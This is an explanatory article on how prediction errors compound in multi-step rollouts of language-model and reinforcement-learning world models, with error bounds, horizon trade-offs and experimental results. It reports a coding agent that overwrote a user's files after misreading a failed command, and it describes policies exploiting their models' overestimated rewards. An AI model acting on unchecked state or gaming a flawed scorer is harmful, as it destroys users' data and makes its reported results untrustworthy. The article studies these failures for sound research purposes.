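# Compounding error in long rollouts of language-model world models

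## How a language model imagines the results of actions

A world model predicts the next state of an environment, or the next observation of it, from the current one and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things hold working models of the world in their minds and try actions out on them before acting. In the early 1990s, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture brought the idea into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Researchers still disagree about what else the term should cover, but planning relies on the prediction of an action's results.

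A language-model world model is a language model used to predict the results of actions, with states, actions and predictions all written as text. For example, given a description of a terminal session and a proposed command, it writes what the terminal would show next. An agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, can use such predictions to try out a plan before acting on it. A rollout is a sequence of imagined steps, with no action in the real environment, and its horizon, or lookahead depth, is the number of steps. In a long rollout, a mistake in an early step becomes part of the input to every later step. Researchers call the resulting growth of error with depth compounding error.

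### A file that is no longer there

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens. Deleting a file called report.txt may print nothing, but a later attempt to read it should return an error. To extend the example, suppose an agent has to free up disk space and then send a colleague the figures in report.txt, which is the largest file in the folder. The agent considers deleting that file first. Here is how the plan would go in reality and in a simulator that loses track of the deletion.

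| Step | Command | Real terminal | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete report.txt | Prints nothing | Prints nothing |
| 2 | Create a folder called archive | Prints nothing | Prints nothing |
| 3 | Move notes.txt into archive | Prints nothing | Prints nothing |
| 4 | Read report.txt | Error: no such file | A page of tidy, invented sales figures |

The simulator's first three outputs matched the real terminal exactly, even though it had the folder's contents wrong. The error didn't show until a command depended on the missing file. Any single observation (what the terminal prints) reveals only part of the state (which files exist), a problem called partial observation.

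The information a simulator receives at each step depends on its design. In the usual prompting set-up, as Long and colleagues describe it, the language model receives a description of the environment, the history of commands and outputs so far, and the new command. During a rollout, the outputs in that history are the model's own. The deletion command stays in the history, so the model can in principle infer that the file is gone. Other designs compress the history into a written state after each step, such as a list of files, and pass on only that state. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, warn that a model which must restate its state as text may leave out important facts. If the list still contains report.txt after step 1, the later steps have no record of the deletion from which to correct it.

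### Propose, simulate, score, act

At every decision, an agent that looks ahead proposes a few candidate actions, such as deleting report.txt or deleting an old log file. For each candidate, the world model generates a rollout, which is a written prediction of the next H steps, where H is the horizon. Usually a language model also predicts the later actions in the rollout, so a deep rollout combines predictions of how the terminal will respond with predictions of what the agent will do next. A scorer, often the same language model under a different prompt, rates each rollout. The agent picks the action a that maximises score(sim(o, a)), where o is the current observation and sim(o, a) is the rollout that starts with a. It then executes that action in the real terminal, reads the real output, and starts again.

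A rollout usually stops before the task is finished, so its score needs a terminal value estimate, which is a guess at how good the rest of the future is from that point. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that runs this loop with a coarse estimate. A language model rates each imagined future several times, and the agent averages the ratings. Each rating is complete (1.0), incorrect (0) or on track (0.5), where "on track" is a judgement about steps that the rollout did not simulate.

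In the file example, the horizon H determines what the agent can find out. With H = 1, deleting report.txt looks excellent because the command succeeds and frees the most space. A scorer that considers the second half of the task might still lower its score, so a good terminal value estimate can partly substitute for a longer rollout. With H = 4, the rollout reaches the command that reads the file, and the harm should appear as an error message, but only if the simulator has kept track of the deletion for three steps. If it has not, the longer rollout is worse than the short one, because the scorer receives a transcript in which the agent deletes the file, reads it anyway and finishes the job.

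### One step at a time, or straight to the end

The rollouts described so far are recursive, meaning that each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. Write M for the world model, s₀ for the real starting state, a₀, a₁ and so on for the actions, and a hat for anything predicted. Then:

ŝ₁ = M(s₀, a₀), ŝ₂ = M(ŝ₁, a₁), ŝ₃ = M(ŝ₂, a₂), …

Only the first call starts from the truth. Wang and colleagues contrast this with direct prediction, in which a model D takes the starting state and the whole action sequence and predicts the state k steps ahead in one call:

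ŝₖ = D(s₀, a₀, …, aₖ₋₁)

Direct prediction feeds no predicted state back into the model, so an earlier mistake can't contaminate a later call. In the file example, the model would read all four commands, including the deletion, as one list. It would also have to work out how the commands interact in a single pass, and it would leave no intermediate states to inspect. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) treats the choice between recursion and direct prediction as a choice of where the difficulty falls. With recursion, it falls at the time of use and grows with the horizon, while with direct prediction it falls in modelling, because the mapping from start to finish becomes harder to learn as the gap widens.

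Theorists have derived bounds on how fast recursive error can grow. When discussing this error, it helps to distinguish two measures. One-step accuracy is how often the world model predicts the next state correctly when given the true history. The first-error rate is the chance that a rollout that has been correct so far goes wrong at the next step. The two can differ considerably because an average over many situations hides the few hard ones, and a long rollout has more chances to run into a hard one.

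### Why text is different

Much of the research on compounding error developed around numerical models. In a simulated robot, the state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, and the error is a distance. A prediction that puts the arm two millimetres off is nearly right and often good enough for planning. Text has no comparable measure of distance. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text world models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that text states are ambiguous and draw on an open vocabulary, that plausible transitions depend on background knowledge, and that a prediction rarely has a single right answer.

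This makes predictions hard to score. "No such file or directory" and "report.txt could not be found" share few words but mean the same thing. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats exact-match accuracy as a lower bound in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, because several wordings can describe the same underlying state. Similarity measures can instead score a wrong prediction too highly. Two listings of a twenty-file folder can differ by one name, which may be the only one that matters. The 2026 survey describes predicted shopping pages that closely match the real page in wording and meaning but omit the product the agent was looking for.

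A language model's predictions stay fluent even when they become less accurate. A numerical simulation that has drifted often looks wrong, with an arm passing through a table or a speed growing without limit. But a language model that invents the contents of a file such as report.txt writes them in the same clean prose it would use for the real contents. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that a model can predict plausible sequences without having learned accurate dynamics, and that ordinary language-model training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons.

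Long and colleagues measured an extreme case in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. An agent acting inside a simulator made by prompting a language model completed 97% of its tasks. When the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, 3% of the tasks succeeded. The agent completed 93% when it played the real game directly, so the consistency ratio (replay success divided by direct success) was about 0.03. In one episode, the agent issued a "put" command that the game does not support. The simulator reported a successful placement, and every later observation agreed with that false report until the task appeared complete, which made the mistake harder to notice.

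Developers build text world models in three ways. The easiest is to prompt an existing language model with a description of the environment, perhaps with a few examples, and ask it what happens next. Developers can instead train the model on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. They can also have a language model write the environment's rules as code, producing a program that keeps an actual list of files and computes the next state. If the language model makes the predictions itself, developers can add grounding, which means giving it real observations, documents or records so that it relies less on its own predictions. In the file example, the grounding might be a saved log of how this terminal responds when someone reads a deleted file.

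### Accurate predictions and better decisions

More accurate predictions of future states do not necessarily help an agent choose better actions. Researchers knew this before anyone planned with language models. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) observed that developers train a world model to predict the next step well, but want it to improve performance on a task. In their experiments, better prediction did not always come with better performance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) reviewed later work in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and reported that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen.

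An agent that picks the highest-scoring candidate action is affected only by prediction errors that change which candidate scores highest. A simulator that garbles the date stamp in every folder listing will score badly on exact match but may never change a decision. Another simulator could be right about 99 commands in 100, lose track of one deletion, and cause the user to lose the report. Correct predictions can also be useless if they don't change what the agent does. For example, an agent that was never going to delete report.txt gains nothing from an accurate simulation of deleting it.

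Predicting the results of actions can help an agent even when the predictions are often wrong. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, had an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model play 134 ALFWorld games. The agent won 81.3% of them when it scored its candidate actions without predicting their outcomes, and 90.3% when it first wrote a one-step prediction for each candidate. Yet when it followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a place it hadn't visited, the object was there only 32% of the time. Chen and Chen's explanation is that writing the predictions makes the agent restate, just before it chooses, what it has already seen and what it believes about where objects tend to be.

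Experimenters can't infer from a rise in task success that the simulator is accurate, or from high accuracy that lookahead helps. They need to know how much perfect foresight would help, as a reference point. Oracle lookahead measures this by showing the agent the true outcome of each candidate action before it chooses.

### What replanning can and cannot repair

In replanning, an agent executes only the first action or actions of a plan, observes the real result and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control, and Zhu credits it with reducing the effect of prediction errors. It works because each real observation replaces an imagined one, so the errors that accumulated over the last rollout need not carry over into the next. For example, if a four-step rollout is badly wrong but begins with a command to list the folder, the agent runs only that harmless command and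 can then plan from the real listing.

The protection from replanning depends on the observation showing that something is wrong. A real terminal also prints nothing after a deletion, so when the agent plans again from the true history, the simulator can again predict results as if report.txt still existed. Even if the agent notices the deletion, replanning cannot reverse it, so unless a backup exists, every later plan starts in a folder without the file.

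Gu and colleagues point out that the web has many actions that are hard to undo, such as submitting an order, creating an account or changing privacy settings. An agent cannot safely explore by trying these actions and backing out, which is their main reason for simulating outcomes. The case for simulating an action is therefore strongest where replanning offers the least protection against a wrong prediction.

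The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page describes a real case similar to the example. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant, had misinterpreted a failed command to create a directory. It allegedly continued as if the directory existed, and the move operations that followed overwrote all but one file. Attempts to undo the damage reportedly failed. The agent was taking real actions based on a false belief about the state, since the record describes no imagined rollout.

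## What the mathematics says about error growth and the best horizon

### The geometric rule

Suppose a rollout that has been correct so far goes wrong at each new step with the same probability e, its first-error rate. The chance that it is still exactly right after t steps is then (1 − e)^t, because it must avoid an error at each of the t steps.

| First-error rate | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
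|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 74.0% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 21.5% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |

Simulators with per-step error rates of 1% and 5% would be hard to tell apart in a short demonstration, but at thirty steps the better one is right more than three times as often. Solving for t shows that the chance of being right falls to one half after about 69 steps at a rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which studies how long language models can keep executing a task, concludes from the same relation that once a model is accurate, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task it can complete.

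The rule assumes a constant error rate, but the rate can change with depth when some situations are harder than others. Suppose half of all rollouts take place in simple folders, with an error rate of 1% per step, and half in messy ones, with a rate of 9%. The average rate is 5%, but after thirty steps 40% of the rollouts are still correct, rather than the 21.5% the rule predicts. Most of the rollouts that are still correct are in simple folders, so the average rate among them falls with depth even though each rollout's own rate stays the same. The rate can also rise, for instance if the model handles longer histories less well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes the average rate across all histories that are still correct from the rate for one particular history.

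The rule also assumes that a rollout never recovers. But a simulator that can still read the deletion command may overlook it at one step and account for it at the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models recovery with illustrative numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 68% of runs avoid failure for thirty steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 93% if they have a 50% chance of recovering at each step.

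Finally, the rule counts every error as fatal, so a garbled date stamp ends a rollout just as surely as a lost file. Much of the dispute over the rule turns on this. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, used it in 2023 to argue that language models are bound to fail at long outputs. With a 1% error rate for each token (a word or piece of a word), a 100-token answer would be fully correct only 37% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only a few tokens carry the decisions that matter, and that the rest become easier to predict as context builds up. They replace the single rate with two:

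P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens among n. Applied to a rollout in which only three of thirty steps matter, and each of those goes wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives an 86% chance of getting all three right. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled their model from other people's findings and haven't fitted it to data, so the gentler decay is a hypothesis. In their account, the text after a key error stays consistent with the mistake, so the result is fluent but wrong.

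### How a small distance grows

When states are lists of numbers, the size of an error can be measured. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) derives a bound on how fast that size can grow. The bound depends on the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states. If two robot arms start 1 mm apart and receive the same command, they end up at most K mm apart.

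Let T be the real environment, M the world model, Δ the largest error M can make in one step, and dₙ the distance between the imagined state ŝₙ and the real state sₙ. Both states start out the same, so d₀ = 0. At step n, the model predicts from the imagined state ŝₙ₋₁, while the environment moves on from the real state sₙ₋₁. We can compare the two results using M(sₙ₋₁, a), which is what the model would have predicted from the real state.

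- The actual prediction, M(ŝₙ₋₁, a), is at most K·dₙ₋₁ away from it, because the model can stretch the old gap by at most K.
- The real next state, T(sₙ₋₁, a), is at most Δ away from it, because that is the most the model can err in one step.

Adding the two distances gives dₙ ≤ Δ + K·dₙ₋₁. Applying this again and again from d₀ = 0 gives

dₙ ≤ Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

The n-step error is at most the one-step error times the sum of Kⁱ for i from 0 to n − 1. Asadi and colleagues prove this for random environments too, using the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions. This distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

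The value of K matters more than the size of Δ once the rollout is long. Here is the bound for a one-step error of 1 mm:

| K | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 mm | 1.9 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| 1 | 1 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm | 30 mm |
| 1.2 | 1 mm | 7.4 mm | 26 mm | 1,182 mm |

When K is below 1, each step shrinks earlier errors, and the total error never exceeds Δ/(1 − K). A room with a thermostat behaves this way because it returns to the same temperature wherever it starts. When K is exactly 1, earlier errors persist without growing, and the total rises linearly. When K is above 1, earlier errors multiply, and the total grows exponentially. The error equals the worst-case bound at every step if the environment multiplies the state by K and the model does the same but always adds Δ.

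The comparison could also have gone through T(ŝₙ₋₁, a), what the real environment would do from the imagined state. K is then the environment's constant instead of the model's, and the theorem allows whichever is smaller. The route through M needs the model to be accurate only at real states, which is where developers measure one-step accuracy. The route through T needs it to be accurate at imagined states too, including ones that could never occur. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the environment's constant, so its version of the bound requires a small one-step error at every state the rollouts visit. High one-step accuracy on true histories therefore limits the error of a long rollout only if the model's output changes little when its input is slightly wrong.

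A model can do well on one of these counts and badly on the other. *HaM-World* (2026) compares a new world model for simulated robots with an established one, TD-MPC2. On a reaching task, the new model's squared error was 1.28 after three steps, against 3.34 for TD-MPC2. After twenty steps, the new model's error was 14.05 and TD-MPC2's was 3.68. TD-MPC2 was already more accurate by step seven, so which model is better depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Developers can lower K by limiting the network's weights. Asadi and colleagues tried this on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Intermediate limits gave the best results, presumably because a model with too low a K can't represent fast movement.

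For text, the distance between two states can be defined as 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. K then can't exceed 1, because no two states are more than 1 apart, and the bound becomes n times the one-step error. With a 1% error rate, the chance of a wrong state after thirty steps is at most 30%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve on this by tracking the overlap between the real and imagined distributions, which is the share of probability they have in common. If the model misplaces at most a fraction e of the probability in any state, each step keeps at least 1 − e of the existing overlap, so at least (1 − e)^t remains after t steps. This is the geometric rule again, but as a lower bound that allows the error rate to vary and the model to recover from errors. However, e must be the highest error rate in any state, not the average.

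The all-or-nothing distance gives trivial and serious errors the same value. If the distance instead measures how similar two states are, K can be far above 1. For example, if two folder listings differ only in whether they include report.txt, reading that file returns a page of figures in one case and an error message in the other.

### From wrong states to wrong values

An agent chooses actions by predicting the reward that will follow, and an error in the predicted state can make the predicted reward wrong at every later step. If old errors neither shrink nor grow, the state can be off by one unit of error after one step, two units after two steps, and so on. Over a horizon of H steps, these errors add up to 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1), or H(H − 1)/2. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a bound of this form, in which the value error over H steps is at most H(H − 1)/2 times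 the one-step model error, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound.

Direct prediction removes part of this growth. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, use a multi-step model, which has a separate function for each depth from 1 to H. For deterministic environments, their Theorem 3 bounds the value error as follows:

- One-step model: H(H − 1)/2 · C₁ + H(H − 1)/2 · C₂
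- Multi-step model: (H − 1) · C₁ + H(H − 1)/2 · C₂

C₁ covers the training error and most of the error from limited data. C₂ covers the extra difficulty of learning from longer action sequences. An error at step h carries over into the remaining H − h steps with a one-step model, but not with a multi-step model. Switching from a one-step to a multi-step model reduces the factor on C₁ from 45 to 9 at H = 10, and from 435 to 29 at H = 30.

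The C₂ term is quadratic for both models, so the multi-step model removes only some of the quadratic growth. The reduction is large only if C₁ is much larger than C₂. Asadi and colleagues expect C₁ to be larger in most cases. In their experiments on three simulated control tasks, with horizons of up to eight steps, agents trained on multi-step rollouts matched or outperformed agents trained on one-step rollouts.

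Many analyses discount future rewards instead of fixing a horizon. They multiply each reward by a factor g for every step of delay, so with g = 0.95 a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − g), here 20 steps. The classic result in this setting, the simulation lemma, bounds the value error by g·e/(1 − g)² when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them exactly right. This bound is quadratic in the effective horizon. Janner and colleagues have a related bound for rollouts that branch off from real states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic growth as the reason they kept those rollouts to fewer than about ten steps.

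Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic. Its proof counts a new share of probability as misplaced at every step, even if some of it was already misplaced, so the total soon exceeds 100%. With g = 0.95 and e = 10%, the lemma allows an error of 38 in a quantity that can't exceed 20, while Lobel and Parr's bound is 13.1. At e = 1%, the two bounds are closer, at 3.8 and 3.2. Nobody can lower the new bound without extra assumptions, because there is a case that reaches it. In that case, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the model has a small chance at each step of entering a state that has no reward and no exit.

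### Where to stop the rollout

A short rollout avoids most of this error, but then the agent has to rely on the terminal value estimate for nearly everything that matters. A long rollout relies on the world model instead. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, put both in one bound. An agent that plans H steps ahead falls short of the best possible performance by at most

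2/(1 − g^H) · [C + p/2 + g^H · v]

where v is the largest error of the terminal value estimate, p is what the agent loses by not finding the best plan in its own simulator, and C is the accumulated model error, made up of terms that grow with depth. The factor g^H shrinks the terminal error. With g = 0.95, it is 0.60 at ten steps and 0.21 at thirty. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the value estimate is the worse of the two components, and *Look Before Leap* (2025) arrives at much the same condition, with the model's uncertainty in place of its error. Asadi and colleagues saw something similar in 2019 when they gave agents at different stages of training a model to plan with in a moon-landing game. The model helped most in the middle. Early on, the model and the value estimate were both poor, and by the end the value estimate was good enough that the model added little.

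This example uses invented numbers to show how a best depth can arise. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor g is 0.95, so the total discounted reward is at most V = 20. The terminal value estimate may be off by as much as v = 4. Once a rollout goes wrong, its estimate of the value from that step on may be off by as much as V.

With no rollout at all, the agent's valuation of an action can be off by 4. One simulated step replaces that error with a gamble. With probability e, the step goes wrong and the error may be as large as V. Otherwise the agent applies its terminal estimate one step later, where discounting has reduced the possible error to g·v = 3.8. The extra step lowers the bound only if

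e·V + (1 − e)·g·v < v, which means e < (1 − g)·v/(V − g·v) = 0.2/16.2 ≈ 1.2%

If the first-error rate is constant, it compares with the threshold in the same way at every depth, so a longer rollout is either always better or always worse. At 1%, the bound falls from 4 towards 3.36 as the horizon grows without limit, and at 2% it rises towards 5.80. An intermediate depth can be best only if the rate starts below the threshold and later rises above it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) report signs of a rising rate in language-model agents on long tasks.

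Suppose the first-error rate at depth h is 0.5% times h. The table splits the bound into a part from simulator errors and a part from the terminal estimate. One row looks slightly off because of rounding.

| Horizon H | First-error rate at the last step | From the simulator | From the terminal estimate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 3.78 | 3.88 |
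| 2 | 1.0% | 0.29 | 3.56 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.56 | 3.33 | 3.88 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.89 | 3.10 | 3.99 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.28 | 2.87 | 4.15 |

Rollouts of two steps are best, while rollouts of five steps are worse than no rollout at all. Even with two steps, the gain is only about 4% of the original bound.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the terminal estimate. If v were 1 instead of 4, the threshold would drop to about 0.26%, and even the first simulated step would raise the bound. If v were 10, the threshold would be about 4.8%. A simulator with a constant first-error rate of 5% can lower the bound only if the terminal estimate can be off by more than 10.3, just over half the scale. A mediocre simulator therefore helps agents with very crude scorers the most. If the rate fell with depth, as it does when rollouts in messy folders fail early, the bound could rise at first and fall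 later, so the best choice would be either no rollout or a very long one.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, identified overfitting as a different reason for stopping early. An agent that cares only about the next reward has one obvious plan. As its horizon lengthens, more plans could turn out to be the best one, depending on how the environment behaves. If the agent has learned its model from little data, one of these plans may look best because of a fluke in the data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions each. They varied the discount factor used for planning, which sets how far ahead the planner effectively looks, but judged the results with the true factor of 0.99. Planning with a lower factor could give better results than using the true one, and the best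 factor rose with the amount of data used to learn the model.

The depth can vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets it from an estimate of how much model error accumulates around each state. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that when the agent stops a rollout where the model becomes unreliable, the future it leaves out still affects any decision whose consequences lie beyond that point. In the worked example, the terminal estimate accounts for 3.56 of the 3.85 at the best depth.

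### Large errors and good choices

These are all upper bounds, so they describe the worst case that the assumptions allow. The worked example assumes that every mistake does the maximum harm from then on, although a real one might be trivial, cancel out against another or disappear after a step. The figure of 4.15 at five steps therefore means that the assumptions alone can't guarantee any benefit from looking five steps ahead, not that doing so would hurt a real agent.

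Errors in the values don't always change the choice either. Suppose two actions are really worth 12 and 10. If the simulator makes both look 3 points worse, they score 9 and 7, and the agent still picks the better one. But if it underrates the first by 3 and overrates the second by 3, they score 9 and 13, and the agent picks the wrong one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If every score is within ε of the true value, the chosen action is worth at most 2ε less than the best one, and the agent picks the best action whenever it beats the runner-up by more than 2ε. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) has the same condition.

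The action gap is the best action's lead over the runner-up, and *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) shows that when it is small, a tiny error can reverse the choice. In the worked example, the rule guarantees the right choice at the best depth only if the gap is more than 7.7 points out of 20. Few decisions are likely to have a gap that large, so in practice an agent depends on its errors being smaller than the bound or shared across the candidate actions.

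An error shared by all actions can be large without doing any harm. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) separates the baseline value that all actions in a state share from the differences between them. An error in the baseline shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. In the file example, a simulator that underestimates the chance that the colleague's mail server will accept the message lowers every plan's score equally. A simulator that fails to record the deletion raises only the score of the plan that deletes report.txt, which can change the ranking.

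Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which ordinary training produces the harmful kind of error. Two programs each leave a log with one entry for success (1) or failure (0) and ten irrelevant entries that are also 1 or 0. The first program succeeds 80% of the time, and its irrelevant entries are 1 in 10% of cases. The second succeeds 30% of the time, and its irrelevant entries are 1 in 90% of cases. The world model can learn only one rate for each program's whole log. The best fit is about 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so the agent always picks the second program, which is worse. A real language model doesn't have this restriction, but it also learns from text in which few words bear on the decision.

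Lee and colleagues also prove a more general limit. A simulator computes its predictions from information the agent already has, so choosing actions based on those predictions can never beat the best possible use of that information, however long or numerous the rollouts. Only a real observation can raise the limit. Most agents fall short of it, so working through an action's consequences step by step may still bring them closer.

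## Evidence from model-based reinforcement learning

Most experiments on compounding error use simulated robots, because simulating the true future takes little compute. Researchers can change only the rollout length and measure how much reward the agent earns.

These experiments use world models in two ways. Some agents simulate possible actions when they make a decision, like the terminal agent in the file example. Others train a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, on simulated experience and then act without simulating anything. Replanning can limit the damage from a bad rollout at decision time, but a bad rollout in training affects the policy itself. Most of the evidence on rollout length comes from using world models for training.

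### Models that fail on their own outputs

A world model usually learns only from real states, so it isn't prepared for the slightly wrong predictions that it receives as input during a rollout. Erik Talvitie described this problem in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014) and *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). He proposed training the model on its own outputs too. The input is a predicted state and the target is the real state that came next, so the model learns to return to the true path after a mistake. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues mention this training as an alternative to their own method of keeping rollouts short.

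In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this remedy on a simulated robot arm. Their latent world model predicts a compressed numerical summary of the camera images instead of the images themselves. They trained the same network in three ways and had each version predict 100 robot steps from the same starting images and actions, using 20 consecutive predictions of five steps each. They also trained a robot policy inside each version.

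| Training of the world model | Image fidelity at the last step | Success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real histories only | 15.5 dB | 61.4% |
| Own predictions fed back, with only the last output in each window corrected | 23.8 dB | 68.0% |
| Own predictions fed back, with every output corrected | 25.2 dB | 71.2% |

Squared pixel error falls tenfold for every 10 dB gained, so the best version's error was about a ninth of the worst version's. The three-point gap in success between the last two rows could be chance, since each figure comes from about 500 test episodes, but the benefit of feeding predictions back is clearer. Even the worst model was useful, because the robot succeeded only 52.0% of the time before any of this training. The policies were trained on 50-step rollouts, and the worst model's images only began to go badly wrong at around step 50.

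### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues kept each rollout too short for much error to build up. But a task may last 1,000 steps, and a short rollout from the beginning would never reach the later ones. They therefore used branched rollouts, which can start from any state the agent has visited in the real environment. Thousands of rollouts of a few steps each, starting at step 1, step 400 or step 900, can together cover the whole task.

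Branching has a cost of its own. An older version of the policy chose the actions that led to the starting states, and the new policy might never go there. The bound that Janner and colleagues derive weighs this cost against model error. With some algebra, it simplifies to

J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2R/(1 − g)² · [g^k · p + k · (1 − g) · m]

J(π) is the discounted reward that policy π earns in the real environment, and J_branch(π) is what it earns in branched rollouts of k steps. R is the largest reward per step, g is the discount factor, p is how much the policy has changed since the agent collected its data, and m is the model's one-step error under the new policy. Longer rollouts shrink the term with p, because the new policy has more time to move away from the old policy's states. But they increase the term with m, because every step adds model error.

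After k steps, one more step improves the guarantee as long as the model's error, m, is less than g^k · p, where p is the change in the policy. With g = 0.95, the best rollout length is 14 steps if p is twice m, and two steps if p is 10% larger than m. If m is at least as large as p, the best length is zero.

Under the first version of the bound, the best rollout length was always zero. Janner and colleagues knew the model's error only under the old policy, and they assumed that the new policy could raise it by as much as 2p. That assumption alone makes the bound worse with every extra step. They then measured how the error changed when the policy changed and the model stayed the same. The error rose, but more slowly when the model had learned from more data. The case for using the model at all therefore rests on this measurement, not on the worst-case bound.

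In the experiments, rollouts stayed one step long on some tasks and grew during training from 1 step to 15 or 25 on others. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the agent needed 300,000 real steps to match what a strong method without a world model achieved in 3 million.

Janner and colleagues varied rollout length on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose task lasts 1,000 steps. The best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to learn from but gave worse results than shorter ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Using only one-step rollouts preserved much of the benefit. A one-step rollout gives the agent almost no foresight, so much of the gain must have come from the extra practice data.

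### How a policy exploits its model

A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to choose plans whose reward the model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Suppose 100 plans each have a true value of 10 points, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have a predicted score of about 12.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, that rises to about 13.2, though the plan's true value is still 10. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that nothing in the usual planning objective keeps the search near the training data. The planner can therefore concentrate on errors that are rare in that data and would barely affect a test of average accuracy.

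Policies trained in a learned model don't always exploit its errors. Janner and colleagues compared the rewards that their trained Hopper policy earned in the model and in the real environment, and found them highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to predict less reward than the policy actually earned, whereas exploitation would lead it to predict more. They attribute this to short rollouts, which give a policy less opportunity to exploit the model's mistakes.

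The scorer can fail even when the predicted states are good. Tang and colleagues trained a network on a small set of expert demonstrations to estimate how much of a task the robot had completed. Rewarding the policy for raising this estimate gave worse results than a plain reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Tang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates in states that no expert had visited, which misled the policy as it explored. The same network worked well for choosing where rollouts should start, which requires only a rough idea of progress.

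The usual defence is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task. The models tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a sign that their predictions may be wrong. Janner and colleagues trained seven models and picked one at random for each step of a rollout, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit any single model's errors.

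### Adapting the horizon to the state

A model may be reliable in one part of an environment and unreliable in another, so no single rollout horizon suits every state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2019) trained an agent to estimate how much model error lay ahead.

The agent already stores real transitions. For each one, it can compare the next state that the model predicts with the next state that really followed. The distance between them, W, is the model's error on that step. The agent then learns the accumulated error E over the next h steps in the same way that it learns the value of future rewards:

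E(s, a, h) = W(s, a) + g · E(s′, a′, h − 1)

Here s′ is the real next state and a′ the next action. The agent estimates the value separately for every horizon from zero up to a maximum, then averages the estimates, giving horizon h a weight proportional to exp(−E/τ), where E is the accumulated error at that horizon. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 0.01, so a horizon with an accumulated error of 0.05 gets less than 1% of the weight of horizon zero, which uses no rollout. They chose gradual weights over a cut-off because the effect of a given error on the value estimate depends on an unknown Lipschitz constant.

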